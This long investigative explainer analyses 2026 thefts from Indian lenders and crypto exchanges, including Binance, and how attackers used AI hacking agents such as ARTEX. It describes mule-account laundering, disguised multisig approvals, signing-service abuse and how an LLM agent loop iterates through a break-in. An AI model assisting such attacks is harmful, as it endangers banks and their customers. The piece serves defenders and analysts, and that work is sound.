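Suppose a thief transfers 250,000 rupees from a lender to a mule account. The account's owner may have rented it out or opened it with somebody else's identity papers. Within minutes, the thief divides the money among accounts at three other banks, and people with cash cards start to withdraw it. To recover the whole sum, investigators have to trace and block money at four banks. If there are hundreds of such payments, they have to do this for each one.

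The first bank to receive the money has little reason to be suspicious, because a payment from a licensed lender to a private individual looks like a loan, and borrowers often spend or withdraw a loan on the day they get it. Better warning signs are the account's history, or several new customers all receiving money from the same lender and passing it on within minutes. When the thieves spread the payments over many banks, each bank sees less of that pattern.

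According to I4C, the thieves' last step was to delete records. This could not have hidden the payments, because the victim's bank and the receiving banks keep their own records, which show how much money went where.

Deleting logs can hide how the attacker got in, which passwords they copied and what they left behind, all of which a company needs to know to repair its systems. A lender with no usable logs may know exactly how much money it lost but still have to guess which of its credentials are safe. This would help explain why some firms that had tried to fix their weaknesses were open to another attack, although CERT-In has not publicly drawn that connection.

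### The two Mumbai lenders

The best-documented large theft of this kind took place in Mumbai in October. On 8 and 9 October, thieves made more than 700 instant transfers from the accounts of two non-bank lenders at ICICI Bank, one of India's largest private banks, taking about $2 million. According to a police complaint seen by Reuters, hackers had compromised the API link used to send loan payment instructions to the bank. VCCircle carried the Reuters story on 30 October.

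The complaint is an allegation made at the start of an investigation. An API link connects a lender to a bank, sometimes through a technology provider, and the complaint's reported wording does not show where the hackers broke in. ICICI Bank did not immediately respond to Reuters.

The average transfer was probably a little under $2,860, based on a total of $2 million and more than 700 transfers. At 90 to 100 rupees to the dollar, that is roughly 260,000 to 290,000 rupees. This is well below the 500,000-rupee IMPS ceiling and an unremarkable size for a personal or small-business loan, so a bank looking at any one of these payments would probably have seen nothing odd about it.

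Three other thefts from the Mumbai area help show how much payment sizes can vary. The first is the VK Venture case. In the second, Apraj's *Cyber Fraudsters Hack Fintech Firm’s Network* reports that Niyogin Fintech found during an audit 21 unauthorised transfers through its AU Small Finance Bank portal to accounts at nine banks. The third, from another of Assainar's *Navi Mumbai Cyber Fraud* reports, involved 215 customers of a digital-payments bank. None of the three has a known link to CRAFTY FALCON.

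| Victim | Total loss (rupees) | Transfers | Average (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Mumbai lenders | about 180–200 million | more than 700 | about 260,000–290,000 or less |
| VK Venture | 19.8 million | 57 | about 347,000 |
| Niyogin Fintech | 52.3 million | 21 | about 2.5 million |
| Payments bank customers | 15.6 million | 523 | about 30,000 |

A limit of 500,000 rupees per payment would have forced the Niyogin thief to make at least 105 transfers instead of 21, but it might have made no difference to the Mumbai lenders. If most of the transfers from those lenders were close to the average size, they would have passed, though the average could also come from a few very large payments among many small ones.

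A lower limit would have hindered the thief more. With a maximum of 100,000 rupees per transfer, stealing the same amount from the Mumbai lenders would have taken between 1,800 and 2,000 transfers. That would take about two days at the pace of the VK Venture theft, which made 700 transfers in 19 hours, but software can send payments far faster if the bank accepts them. The limit would also have blocked every genuine loan above 100,000 rupees unless the lender made exceptions, and an intruder who had studied the lender's software might find those exceptions. At the payments bank, where the average transfer was about 30,000 rupees, even this limit would probably have stopped little.

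Daily limits on total payouts are harder to get around, but they too have to leave room for normal business. If the Mumbai losses were evenly divided between the two lenders and the two days, each lender lost 45 to 50 million rupees a day. A digital lender that makes 1,000 loans of 50,000 rupees on an ordinary day pays out 50 million. A daily limit high enough for such a lender would have reduced the loss only if the thief's payments came on top of a full day's genuine ones. I4C advised firms to set both daily and per-payment limits and to watch for payments going out unusually fast. Watching for fast payments seems the most useful here, because an attacker can easily keep each payment small but can't make hundreds of extra payments in a short time without raising the rate.

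The Mumbai loss was large but not extraordinary compared with other thefts that autumn. The Hindi newspaper Jagran reported on 17 November that 12 non-bank lenders in and around Delhi had lost more than 65 crore (650 million) rupees in three months, or about 54 million each. The Mumbai lenders lost 90 to 100 million each if they shared the loss equally. A day earlier, the Malayalam newspaper Madhyamam (2026) had put losses among non-bank lenders at more than 300 crore (3 billion) rupees over three months. If that is right, the Mumbai case made up 6 or 7 per cent of the total. Mathrubhumi gave the same figure in October, so both reports may rely on the same estimate.

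The dates do not fit the holiday pattern very well, because 8 and 9 October 2026 were a Thursday and a Friday. The transfers could have taken place overnight, when few people were watching, but the reported details of the complaint don't include the times. Bank branches were closed on 10 October, the second Saturday of the month, which may have slowed the response if the lenders discovered the theft late on Friday.

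No source links the Mumbai theft to CRAFTY FALCON. The Reuters story came out five days before CERT-In published the name, and no later report seems to make the connection. The circumstances are similar, since the thieves used a lender's disbursement API to send hundreds of instant payments. CERT-In's October warning about such thefts, which it updated in November, came out on the second day of the transfers, but the agency had presumably begun work on it because of earlier cases. A different gang, or an insider with access to the API credentials, could also have stolen the money in the same way.

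There also appear to be no published reports of arrests in the Mumbai case, or of any of the $2 million being recovered. The payments bank in Navi Mumbai refunded 215 customers and froze about 1.8 million rupees, but the frozen money was still in the bank's internal accounts.

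## How wallet keys are stolen and exchanges drained

Poireault's account of the November advisory has one sentence on cryptocurrency, which reports stolen wallet keys and emptied wallets at exchanges and "virtual digital asset service providers". The second category is broader than exchanges. Since March 2023, India's anti-money-laundering rules have covered businesses that swap, transfer or store virtual digital assets for other people, so a company that only stores customers' coins would count. Poireault doesn't say how the attacker found the keys, whether they belonged to hot or cold wallets, which coins the victims lost, or whether the coins were the customers' or the company's own. CERT-In describes open test environments and abused cloud services in the campaign as a whole, but no published detail shows that the attacker used them to reach an exchange's keys.

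### Copying the key

An intruder inside an exchange can steal its coins by obtaining a wallet key or by getting the exchange's systems to sign a fraudulent transfer. CERT-In's warning describes the theft of keys.

A thief can copy a key and leave the original in place, so the exchange's wallet keeps working and nothing looks wrong until the thief moves the coins. In a simple hot wallet, the key or the password that unlocks it is stored on a server and possibly in that server's backups. The exchange KuCoin lost about $280 million in September 2020 after thieves obtained the keys to its hot wallets.

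A stolen key is harder to recover from than a stolen password, because nobody can assign a new key to an existing Bitcoin address or ordinary Ethereum account. The exchange has to create a new wallet and move the coins there before the thief takes them. If it removes the intruder from its network but keeps using the old wallet, the thief can still steal from that wallet weeks later, on a day when the balance is high.

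### Getting the exchange to sign

In the other method, the attacker gets the exchange to sign a transfer without taking the key. Like a lender's bank, an exchange's signing service acts on any request that arrives with the right credentials from the right part of the network. An intruder who controls the software that sends those requests can therefore request a transfer to his own address and receive a valid signature.

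Where people approve transfers, the intruder can try to deceive them. Suppose three managers must each approve a transfer from a cold wallet. Their screens show a routine payment of 500 coins to one of the exchange's own addresses, but an intruder has altered the software behind the screens, and the instruction they are really signing gives him the whole wallet. When all three approve it, the network carries out the instruction because the signatures are genuine.

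Keeping a key offline is a good defence against copying, unless an employee has left a backup on the exchange's network. It does not prevent theft if someone connects the device holding the key and approves a disguised transfer.

Requiring several people to approve a transaction also protects against key copying, but only where the blockchain itself enforces the rule. Extra approvers protect against deception only if they check the transaction independently, because three people reading the same false screen offer little more protection than one. Neither measure covers the ordinary hot wallet, which signs small withdrawals automatically.

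### Three thefts compared

Thieves stole large sums from two Indian exchanges, WazirX and CoinDCX, before CERT-In issued its warning. They stole far more from Binance, the world's largest exchange, six days before the warning.

| | WazirX | CoinDCX | Binance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 18 July 2024 | 19 July 2025 | 29 October 2026 |
| Loss | about $235 million | about $44 million | about $6.34 billion |
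| Way in | disputed | an employee's laptop, according to police | a fake job interview, after an earlier tampered download |
| How the thieves moved the coins | approvers signed a disguised transaction | not made public | the thieves misused an internal signing service |
| Established role of AI | none | none | the thieves used one of Binance's internal AI tools |

### WazirX

WazirX kept the stolen coins in an Ethereum wallet with six keyholders, five of its own and one from Liminal, which provides software and services for storing coins. A transfer needed approval from three of WazirX's keyholders and then from Liminal's. WazirX's staff kept their keys on hardware devices, and the wallet was supposed to send coins only to addresses on an agreed list. This design was close to what a security consultant would recommend.

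In its preliminary findings, WazirX described a mismatch between what Liminal's interface displayed and what the keyholders signed. It suspected that the attacker had substituted an instruction that handed over control of the wallet. After that, the attacker no longer needed anyone's approval, and the list of permitted addresses no longer restricted transfers.

The hardware devices were a weak check because such devices often can't show a complicated Ethereum instruction in readable form. They may display only a string of characters, which the user has to take on trust. The devices kept the keys secret, but their owners used them to sign the wrong instruction.

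How the attacker got far enough to arrange this is still in dispute. Liminal said nobody had breached its systems and pointed to WazirX's computers, while WazirX said a forensic examination of its signers' laptops had found no sign of a break-in. In January 2025 the United States, Japan and South Korea jointly blamed North Korea. WazirX lost nearly half of its customers' assets and did not resume trading until October 2025.

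### CoinDCX

A year and a day after the WazirX theft, thieves stole about $44 million from CoinDCX. The company said the thieves had broken into a server and reached an internal account it used to supply coins for trading on a partner exchange. Customers' coins were in separate wallets, and CoinDCX covered the loss from its own funds.

Police in Bengaluru arrested a CoinDCX software engineer whose work laptop the thieves had apparently used to get into the exchange's systems. He denied taking part in the theft. According to press reports, he had been doing paid freelance work for strangers on the laptop, and the police suspected that one of the supposed clients had sent him malicious files.

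CoinDCX has not made clear publicly whether the thieves copied a key or used the server's existing access to send the coins. In its police complaint, the company reported that somebody sent out a single USDT, a coin worth about one dollar, at 2:37 on a Saturday morning, before the large transfers. That detail resembles CERT-In's later description of CRAFTY FALCON.

### How the thieves got into Binance

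The Binance theft took at least four months to prepare. According to initial findings that Binance (2026) published on 3 November, it began in June, when an engineer on the team that runs the wallet systems searched for a popular AI coding tool. He installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. A person familiar with the incident told Reuters that the thieves had advertised the tampered version, which put it above the real one in the search results (The Straits Times, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack*, 2026).

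Binance noticed, replaced the engineer's computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

In September they approached a different engineer through a genuine job-hunting site, where his profile mentioned his work at Binance. A supposed project director arranged two rounds of interviews, the first with someone posing as a recruiter on live video and the second with the "CEO" of a company that did not exist. The interviewers then asked the engineer to download code as part of an assessment, and he did so on his Binance-issued computer, according to *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (Markovic, 2026). The code contained malware that Binance's security software failed to recognise. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers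 later removed traces of the break-in.

Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attempts in 2026. If that count is right, it stopped nearly all of them but still lost more than any other exchange in history.

On 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two more machines. On one, which belonged to the engineer they had tricked in June, they found a token that let its holder start new programs on Binance's servers. Nine days later they logged in to the other, which belonged to an engineer who wrote wallet software, and used the stolen credentials to launch a program that started the theft.

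### How they used Binance's signing service

Binance's first notice, the *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, reported "no evidence of any wallet private key leak". It also suggested that the thieves worked from the laptop of a DevOps engineer, who keeps the company's servers and software running. According to the findings of 3 November, they instead used his credentials on a colleague's computer. The conclusion about the keys is still consistent with Binance's account, which now says that the attackers gained access to an internal signing service and used it outside the normal withdrawal process. *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance*, by TRM Labs, a company that traces stolen coins, also points to the systems that sign transactions for the hot wallets.

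Binance protected at least one of the hot wallets with multi-party computation, in which several computers each hold a fragment of a key and jointly produce a signature without ever combining the fragments. This left no complete key for a thief to copy. But the computers still sign whatever the signing service sends them, and the thieves were giving that service instructions.

Starting at 20:05 UTC, five hot wallets sent out 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, in four minutes. Other wallets lost coins on the Solana and Optimism networks. Greig puts the value of these first transfers at almost $400 million. An internal alert prompted Binance to investigate, but the exchange then lost another 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $1.4 billion.

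Those amounts come to $1.8 billion, so roughly $4.5 billion of the loss must have come from other transfers. The attackers probably took much of that money using an Ethereum feature called EIP-7702, which lets an account give some of its powers to a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain. They got the signing service to approve this for a contract they controlled. The contract could then move coins out of a Binance hot wallet without further requests to Binance.

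Binance suspended withdrawals, but the thieves no longer needed its withdrawal system. The permissions they had obtained were on the blockchain and remained valid even with the hot wallet service switched off. Binance had to cancel them with new signed transactions, which it had no quick way of producing because the key was divided. Its staff worked out a special procedure during the theft. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56 UTC, nearly four hours after the first, and Binance cleared the contract's permissions 14 minutes later.

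Dividing the key made it hard to copy but also delayed the rescue. An exchange that divides its keys therefore needs to rehearse cancelling permissions quickly. The delay isn't a good reason to go back to keeping a whole key on one server.

### What Binance recovered

Binance says it and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent of what the thieves took. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest dollar-linked coins, reported freezing more than $1.5 billion and more than $800 million respectively (Huamani, 2026, *Binance flags 'potential security issue,' says approximately $6.3 billion impacted*, Associated Press). These two amounts make up about four-fifths of the $2.85 billion.

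Binance promised to cover the loss and began restoring withdrawals on 1 November. Few exchanges could absorb a theft that large, and WazirX could not absorb one less than 4% as large.

The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state-sponsored group that it also holds responsible for stealing $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, denied the accusation and called it "absurd".

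### What AI had to do with it

In the Binance case, the engineer who installed the tampered program in June was trying to get an AI coding tool. The thieves exploited the popularity of such tools, but they could have used any other sought-after program as bait.

The internal AI tool matters more because it helped the attackers get from one engineer's computer to two others. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among their techniques, but neither Markovic nor The Straits Times describes what the tool normally did. If it could read files or run commands for several engineers, it would have been valuable to an intruder because, like the cloud management services in CERT-In's cases, it already had permission to do what the intruder wanted.

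At Binance, the AI tool belonged to the victim, whereas the attacker CERT-In described in India used their own AI hacking tools to find and exploit weaknesses. Binance's list of techniques does not include hacking by AI agents, and the most important step in September was a conversation between people on a video call. The thieves may have used AI to write their malware or prepare their false identities, as many criminals now do, but Binance has not reported any evidence of it.

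### Crypto thefts in 2026

Thieves had stolen $8.74 billion in cryptocurrency in 2026 by 2 November, compared with $2.51 billion in 2025, according to the Coinspeaker news article *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026). A single theft from Binance accounts for nearly three-quarters of the 2026 total. The research firm Chainalysis calls it the largest crypto theft in history and estimates the loss at $6.4 billion, slightly more than Binance's own estimate (*The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit*, 2026).

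A single theft can distort a year's total. Excluding the largest theft in each year, losses more than doubled, from about $1 billion in 2025 (without Bybit) to about $2.4 billion in ten months of 2026 (without Binance). The 2026 figure includes about $290 million stolen from the trading platform Drift, another theft that investigators have linked to North Korea.

The size of the increase depends heavily on whose figures are used. Chainalysis had earlier put 2025 thefts at more than $3.4 billion, and from that starting point the underlying rise would be closer to a quarter. Research firms differ over which incidents to include and how to price the coins, so their totals are hard to compare.

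These figures don't show how much CRAFTY FALCON took. Researchers can count only thefts that a victim discloses or that someone recognises on the blockchain. CERT-In named no exchange, so the losses it had in mind may be included in the total under a company's name or missing from it.

### Which thefts resemble CERT-In's description

The CoinDCX theft comes closest to the attacks CERT-In described in November 2026. The thieves broke into a server, reached an account the company used for its own operations, sent a tiny test payment and chose the early hours of a Saturday, all of which match CERT-In's description exactly or closely. But the police suspect that the thieves got in by tricking an employee, while CRAFTY FALCON typically got in through an open test environment. Sending a small payment first is also an obvious precaution for any thief, so the likeness is weak evidence that the same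 people were involved.

In the middle stage of the Binance theft, the attackers collected credentials, moved from machine to machine and used the company's own systems against it, as CRAFTY FALCON did. The theft also began at night, at 1:35 am in India and 4:05 am in Singapore, although on an ordinary working Friday. But the Binance attackers got in by deceiving people over several months and, as far as Binance can tell, emptied the wallets without taking a key. No public evidence links CRAFTY FALCON to the theft, although it came less than a week before CERT-In's advisory.

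The WazirX theft has the least in common with the warning. The attacker deceived a group of human approvers, and CERT-In does not mention such deception in its description of the exchange thefts.

If CERT-In chose the words "wallet keys" carefully, it was describing a simpler crime than the thefts at WazirX and Binance. Both exchanges had made their keys difficult to copy, so the thieves had to obtain valid signatures another way. A thief who steals a key copies it from a wallet without that protection. This might have happened at CoinDCX, but none of the three thefts is a confirmed case of a stolen wallet key, and none is known to have involved AI hacking tools.

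## What AI did in the attacks, and who may be behind them

Poireault reports that CERT-In saw attackers use the AI hacking tools ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and Cairn against Indian financial firms, sometimes in combination. All three are publicly available.

### The tools

ARTEX is the best documented of them, because an attacker used it against South Korean banks a few weeks before CERT-In named CRAFTY FALCON. A Chinese security engineer who goes by Autumn published it in 2026 on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to the Reuters report *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (Claims Journal, 2026). It automates penetration testing, including searching for weaknesses and planning a route through them, as Lee (2026) explains in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*. Its GitHub page said it was intended for personal learning, code research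 and local technical checks, and told users not to try it on real websites or online systems.

ARTEX has no language model of its own. The user connects it to an outside one, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, and that model makes the decisions. The company running the model may notice the misuse and cut the user off. But the user can then switch to another company's model, or download one and run it on a private machine, where its developer can't monitor it.

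On 8 October the developer announced that ARTEX would become closed source because of the misuse, with no further public versions or support, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). The developer said the tool was meant to help organisations test their security, and denied responsibility for illegal use. The GitHub page soon disappeared. This makes the tool harder for new users to find, but people who had already downloaded it can still alter their copies and republish them under other names.

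Poireault reports that ARTEX builds on PentAGI, a framework in which several AI agents work together using whichever language model the user connects. A development team called VXControl published PentAGI as an open-source tool for security testing. A programmer using the name Ed1s0nZ published CyberStrikeAI, another penetration testing framework, on GitHub. Poireault calls Cairn an "attack search engine", which suggests a program that looks for promising routes into a system, but he doesn't describe it further.

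### How an agent works through a break-in

A language model only produces text, so an AI hacking tool connects it to an ordinary program that can run commands, and the two pass information back and forth.

The user gives the tool a target and a goal. The program scans the target and sends the results to the model, which picks a next step and writes a short script for it. The program runs the script and sends the output, often an error message, back to the model. The model then revises the script or tries something else, and the cycle repeats until the tool reaches the goal, has nothing left to try or hits a limit the user has set.

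Suppose a lender hires a tester to examine an old test server, and the tester uses such a tool. The first scan finds three services, including a staff page that nobody has updated for years. The model writes a script to check whether the page still responds to outsiders. The script fails because the page only accepts requests in an older format. The model identifies the format from the error, rewrites the script and gets a response. A person could do the same, but might need ten minutes to look up the format.

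If each cycle takes 30 seconds, one agent can make 120 attempts in an hour, and ten agents can make 1,200. Most of the attempts may be useless, because models misread results and follow dead ends, but a failed attempt takes so little time that the tool can make thousands of them. In a tool with several agents, one typically divides up the work and the others report back, so a password that one agent finds is available to the rest.

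Speed alone is poor evidence that an attacker used AI, because conventional scanners have for decades been able to quickly check thousands of machines for known weaknesses. Signs that the attack adapted to what it met are better evidence. A scanner runs prewritten tests and simply records any unexpected answer before moving on, while an AI agent can change its plan in response.

### CERT-In's evidence

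The most direct evidence is that CERT-In saw the tools themselves. Investigators can identify a tool from files it leaves on a victim's server, from a recognisable pattern in its requests, or by finding it running on a server the attacker left open. Files are strong evidence that someone used the tool. A request pattern is weaker evidence, because programs that share code, such as ARTEX and PentAGI, may produce the same one. CERT-In has not published what it saw.

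If the traces are correctly identified as ARTEX's, ordinary automation such as a conventional scanner can't explain them. But they don't show how much of the attack ARTEX carried out. A thief might use it to find an open test server and then do everything else by hand. A company would also need to rule out its own security testers, who may have run one of these tools on the same server with permission.

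CERT-In also found large numbers of scripts tailored to particular victims. Many did the same job with small differences, and the attackers had refined them in rapid succession. The agency considers this pattern consistent with AI-generated code. The cycle of trying, failing and revising would leave a slightly different script for every failed attempt.

Similar scripts can also accumulate without AI. Programmers save successive versions of their code, and criminals have long used software that generates variants of a malicious file to evade antivirus programs. To distinguish these from a language model's work, an investigator would check whether each version fixed the problem that had stopped the last one, and how quickly it appeared. Software that makes random variants does not respond to errors, and a person needs minutes to read an error and rewrite the code. If corrected versions arrived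 every few seconds, a language model almost certainly wrote them. CERT-In may have the timestamps to show this, but the press accounts don't include any. Even if a model wrote the scripts, a person could have pasted the error messages into a chatbot and run whatever it wrote.

CERT-In's evidence that agents worked in parallel is weaker. On 15 October, it called the parallel operations "consistent with the documented multi-agent capability of these tools", so it was inferring partly from what the tools can do. Conventional scanners also work on many machines at once, and a gang can divide the work among its members. In its 20 November advisory, CERT-In referred to "multiple agents or automated workers", which leaves open whether a language model directed all of them.

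Together, the tools and the scripts make it very likely that AI contributed to at least some of the attacks. If AI played no part, CERT-In must have misidentified several tools, and the scripts must have had an unrelated cause.

### From days to a few hours

CERT-In said that AI tools had cut the time between first access and final impact from days to a few hours in the campaign it described on 15 October. It has not said what it was comparing the campaign with, which might have been earlier thefts from Indian firms or its general experience of how long such crimes take. The most useful comparison would be with attackers of similar skill who broke into similar firms without AI, but CERT-In has not published one.

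Some criminals were already much faster than this. The American security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", which is how long an intruder takes to get from the first machine to another on the same network. The fastest criminal break-in of 2025 took 27 seconds by this measure, according to its *Frontier AI for Defenders*. In one incident, the criminal group Snarky Spider went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes, SiliconANGLE reports. Neither source mentions whether the attackers used AI.

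These are extreme cases, and reaching a second machine or copying some files takes less work than figuring out how a lender pays out its loans. But they show that skilled people with prepared scripts can carry out an attack in a few hours. A theft may also take only an afternoon, whoever is doing it, if the company has left its payment credentials in plain text on the first server the intruder reaches.

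The time CRAFTY FALCON spent studying each victim's software would be better evidence of whether it used AI. A skilled person would normally need days to take apart a lender's unfamiliar application and build an attack to fit it. If the attacker did this within a few hours, at one firm after another with different software, AI would be by far the most likely explanation. CERT-In has reported both the short times and the tailored attacks, but in separate advisories, and has not said they occurred at the same firms.

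CERT-In goes further in its November advisory, saying that the tools allow attackers to "execute complete attack chains autonomously at machine speed". IANS describes the same tools more cautiously, as able to carry out large parts of an attack with minimal human intervention. Both descriptions are of what the tools can do, and they may have carried out only part of any actual attack. The advisory, as reported, does not give an example of a theft that an agent carried out from start to finish.

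### Assisted or autonomous

In an AI-assisted attack, a person runs the operation and asks a model for help with parts of it, such as writing a script or explaining an error. In an autonomous attack, a person sets a target and a goal, and an AI agent chooses and carries out the steps. Many attacks fall between the two, with a person approving the riskier steps or taking over when the agent gets stuck.

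CERT-In's evidence supports the claim that AI at least assisted the attackers. Tools such as ARTEX are built to run by themselves, so agents probably handled some stages in India without supervision, most likely the scanning and the first attempts to get in. The later stages are harder to judge. An agent that found a payment API could learn to call it by reading the code and trying small variations, but a thief with a stolen credential and a list of accounts could send the same payments with a simple script.

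People had to recruit or buy mule accounts, give the tool the account numbers, and arrange for others to withdraw the cash before the banks reacted. The choice of weekends and holidays also looks like a human decision, though software can follow the schedule once it is set.

Stealing crypto takes fewer accomplices than stealing ordinary money. A program can create a new wallet in well under a second, without a bank or an identity document, and send stolen coins to it. An AI agent that found an exchange's wallet key could complete the theft by itself, though the thief might still need help converting the coins to ordinary money. CERT-In has not reported such a case.

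CERT-In found on 15 October that the weaknesses were conventional, which suggests that the attackers used AI mostly for labour. Finding a password in a public code repository takes little ingenuity, but someone has to look for it, and until recently few skilled criminals would have spent days searching a small lender's systems.

Cheaper labour can make small firms worth attacking. As a rough example, suppose one firm in ten has a weakness that leads to its money. If a gang hires an expert who costs $500 a day and needs three days to examine each firm, it spends $15,000 for each success. If an agent can examine a firm for $20, each success costs $200. A lender from which a thief could take only $10,000 would not be worth attacking with the expert but would be well worth attacking with the agent, even though its security is the same.

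Two of CRAFTY FALCON's methods, tailoring attacks to each victim's software and exploiting new flaws as soon as they became public, used to require a specialist. AI may have made them possible for people who could not have used them a few years ago.

### The South Korean break-ins

The evidence that an attacker used ARTEX is much stronger in South Korea. Break-ins at the country's banks came to light on 30 September, and by 6 October officials believed that somebody had used ARTEX, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). A day later CrowdStrike published its own findings in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). Its researchers had more evidence than CERT-In has published, because the attacker had left folders open on the internet.

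CrowdStrike linked the attacks to one internet address, where a server was running ARTEX. In an open folder on that server, the researchers found a document with instructions in Chinese for a language model to carry out penetration tests. The document contained the address of a second server, in Hong Kong, which CrowdStrike considers the attacker's main one. Coker (2026) reports in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* that this second server held ARTEX's settings, records of sessions with Claude Code, and files of notes that the program keeps between sessions. Claude Code is a program from the AI company Anthropic that lets a language model write and run software.

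Investigators could therefore read some of what the attacker had typed. CERT-In's published evidence instead shows what happened at the victim firms, so an investigator has to guess from it what a person or a model decided.

The records also show that the attacker combined products from different companies. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, a Chinese model. For additional Claude Code sessions, the attacker used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, and Grok 4.6, from the American company xAI. Claude Code can work with other companies' models, so a record of a session does not prove that one of Anthropic's models wrote the answers. This complicates the widespread description of the case as a hacker using Claude. Anthropic can refuse or monitor only the requests that reach its own models, which limits its ability to prevent such attacks.

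The attacker's role is fairly clear. A person directed the tools at financial firms and switched between models, and somebody wrote or obtained the instructions in Chinese. According to CrowdStrike, the attacker asked Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data and asked for help finding Telegram groups that trade it. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's tracking of attackers, described the case to reporters as a human using AI agents. He considered it significant because one person could attack many organisations in a very short time.

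Meyers went further in an interview on 20 October. When asked what AI had enabled this rather unskilled attacker to do, he replied "All of it" (Moon, 2026, *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*). He meant technical work, such as finding flaws in websites and exploiting the way they pass requests to their databases. The goal and the plan to sell the data came from a person. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it gains from alarming accounts of them, but the session records support what Meyers said about the tools.

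Meyers put equal weight on the victims' security. At several firms the attacker got in through supporting systems, including a service where loan brokers could check the progress of applications and a mobile system for employees, and never had to break into the main banking platform. He argued that banks that tested only their central systems had left these exposed. India's open test environments were a similar problem, because their owners did not think them worth guarding.

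By 22 October regulators had confirmed break-ins at 16 financial companies, with data on about 100,000 people exposed. Roughly two-thirds of those people were affected by breaches at two banks, Yegaram Savings Bank, which reported 40,000, and Shinhan Bank, which reported 25,000. The breaches affected 119 people at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank. Shinhan's exposed data included names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits, which loan scammers could use.

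It isn't certain that one person was responsible for all 16. CrowdStrike said on 7 October that the number of organisations affected was unconfirmed. By then, Korean authorities had counted 33 internet addresses used in the break-ins, far more than the two servers CrowdStrike described. However, a single attacker can easily route traffic through dozens of addresses.

The reports from South Korea describe stolen data but no stolen money, so the case is good evidence that a person with little skill can use ARTEX to break into financial firms and copy customer records. It is much weaker evidence about the later stages of the Indian thefts, in which the attacker had to learn how a company moved its money and then make it transfer funds.

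Anthropic did not respond to Reuters' request for comment and appears not to have commented publicly on the case since. The coverage includes no comment from DeepSeek, Zhipu AI or xAI. Without the four companies' records, outsiders can't tell whether any of them noticed the attacker, refused requests or closed an account.

### Who attacked the Korean banks

CrowdStrike concluded with "moderate confidence" that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. In one Claude Code session, the user asked for a security researcher's CV and supplied personal details, including an age of 26 and a home in Guangdong province. Many headlines were about this young man.

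The CV is weaker evidence than the headlines suggest. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* that a date of birth given earlier did not match the age, and that CrowdStrike could not firmly link the details to the attacker. The user might have been writing a CV for a friend or inventing an identity to use in job applications. A man who answered a phone number in CrowdStrike's report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter. When the report came out, South Korean authorities had not identified or charged anyone.

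CrowdStrike assessed the attacker's language from the Chinese-language prompts and the use of ARTEX, a Chinese-developed tool, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The prompts are reasonable evidence, although an attacker could copy a Chinese prompt from the internet without being able to read it. The use of ARTEX adds little further evidence.

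### The link to China

CERT-In has not publicly said where CRAFTY FALCON comes from. Poireault notes that most earlier malicious campaigns involving the tools CERT-In found were linked to China-based attackers, but that anyone could use them. The earlier campaigns therefore don't establish that Chinese hackers robbed the Indian firms.

The earlier campaigns are some evidence that the attackers are based in China, because a tool written by a Chinese programmer probably spreads first among people who read Chinese. If investigators initially put the chance that an attacker is based there at 20 per cent, and attackers there are three times as likely as others to use ARTEX, finding ARTEX would raise the chance to about 43 per cent. Finding CyberStrikeAI as well would raise it to about 69 per cent if the same ratio applied and the choice of one tool had no connection with the choice of the other.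 But people who collect hacking tools tend to download several from the same places, so the second discovery adds much less.

The evidence from earlier campaigns may also be partly circular. The assessment linking the South Korean attacker to China rested partly on the attacker's use of ARTEX. If analysts then cite that case as a reason to suspect China whenever ARTEX turns up elsewhere, they count the same clue twice.

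At least one case is a clear exception to the pattern. In early 2026 Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking criminal had used AI services to break into hundreds of companies' firewalls, and the security firm Team Cymru found CyberStrikeAI, a tool of Chinese origin, running on a server involved in that campaign.

Public tools have always been poor evidence of identity for this reason, and the rebranding that CERT-In observed makes them even less reliable. An attacker can rename ARTEX and translate its instructions. Another attacker who wants to mislead investigators can leave it unchanged and have a language model add a few Chinese comments to a script.

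"China-based" could also describe a state intelligence service, an organised gang or a 26-year-old working alone. The Indian thefts look like crimes for profit, and the sums reported would be trivial to a large state. That doesn't rule out a state, since North Korea steals to fund its government, but the tools are no stronger evidence for the Chinese government than for a student in Guangdong.

The mule accounts were in India, which suggests that someone involved had contacts there. They are weak evidence of where the hackers were, because criminals anywhere can rent such accounts through intermediaries.

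### One attacker or several

Reporters use the name CRAFTY FALCON for different things. Poireault uses it for a previously undocumented threat actor, meaning a person or group behind attacks, while IANS uses it for the campaign. The difference matters because a campaign could involve several gangs that share a method.

Security analysts normally create such a label for a cluster of similar break-ins. They compare the servers the attackers used, the programs they left behind, their working hours and their habits. If the resemblance is strong enough, the analysts treat the cluster as the work of one actor until they learn otherwise. CrowdStrike, for example, used to track several North Korean attackers as a single group called LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA, but later concluded that it had become three, two of which concentrate on cryptocurrency. According to CrowdStrike's *LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA Evolves into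 Three Adversaries*, the three still share tools and infrastructure. If separate groups can share even private tools and servers, analysts can't conclude from a shared public tool that the same attacker was behind two break-ins.

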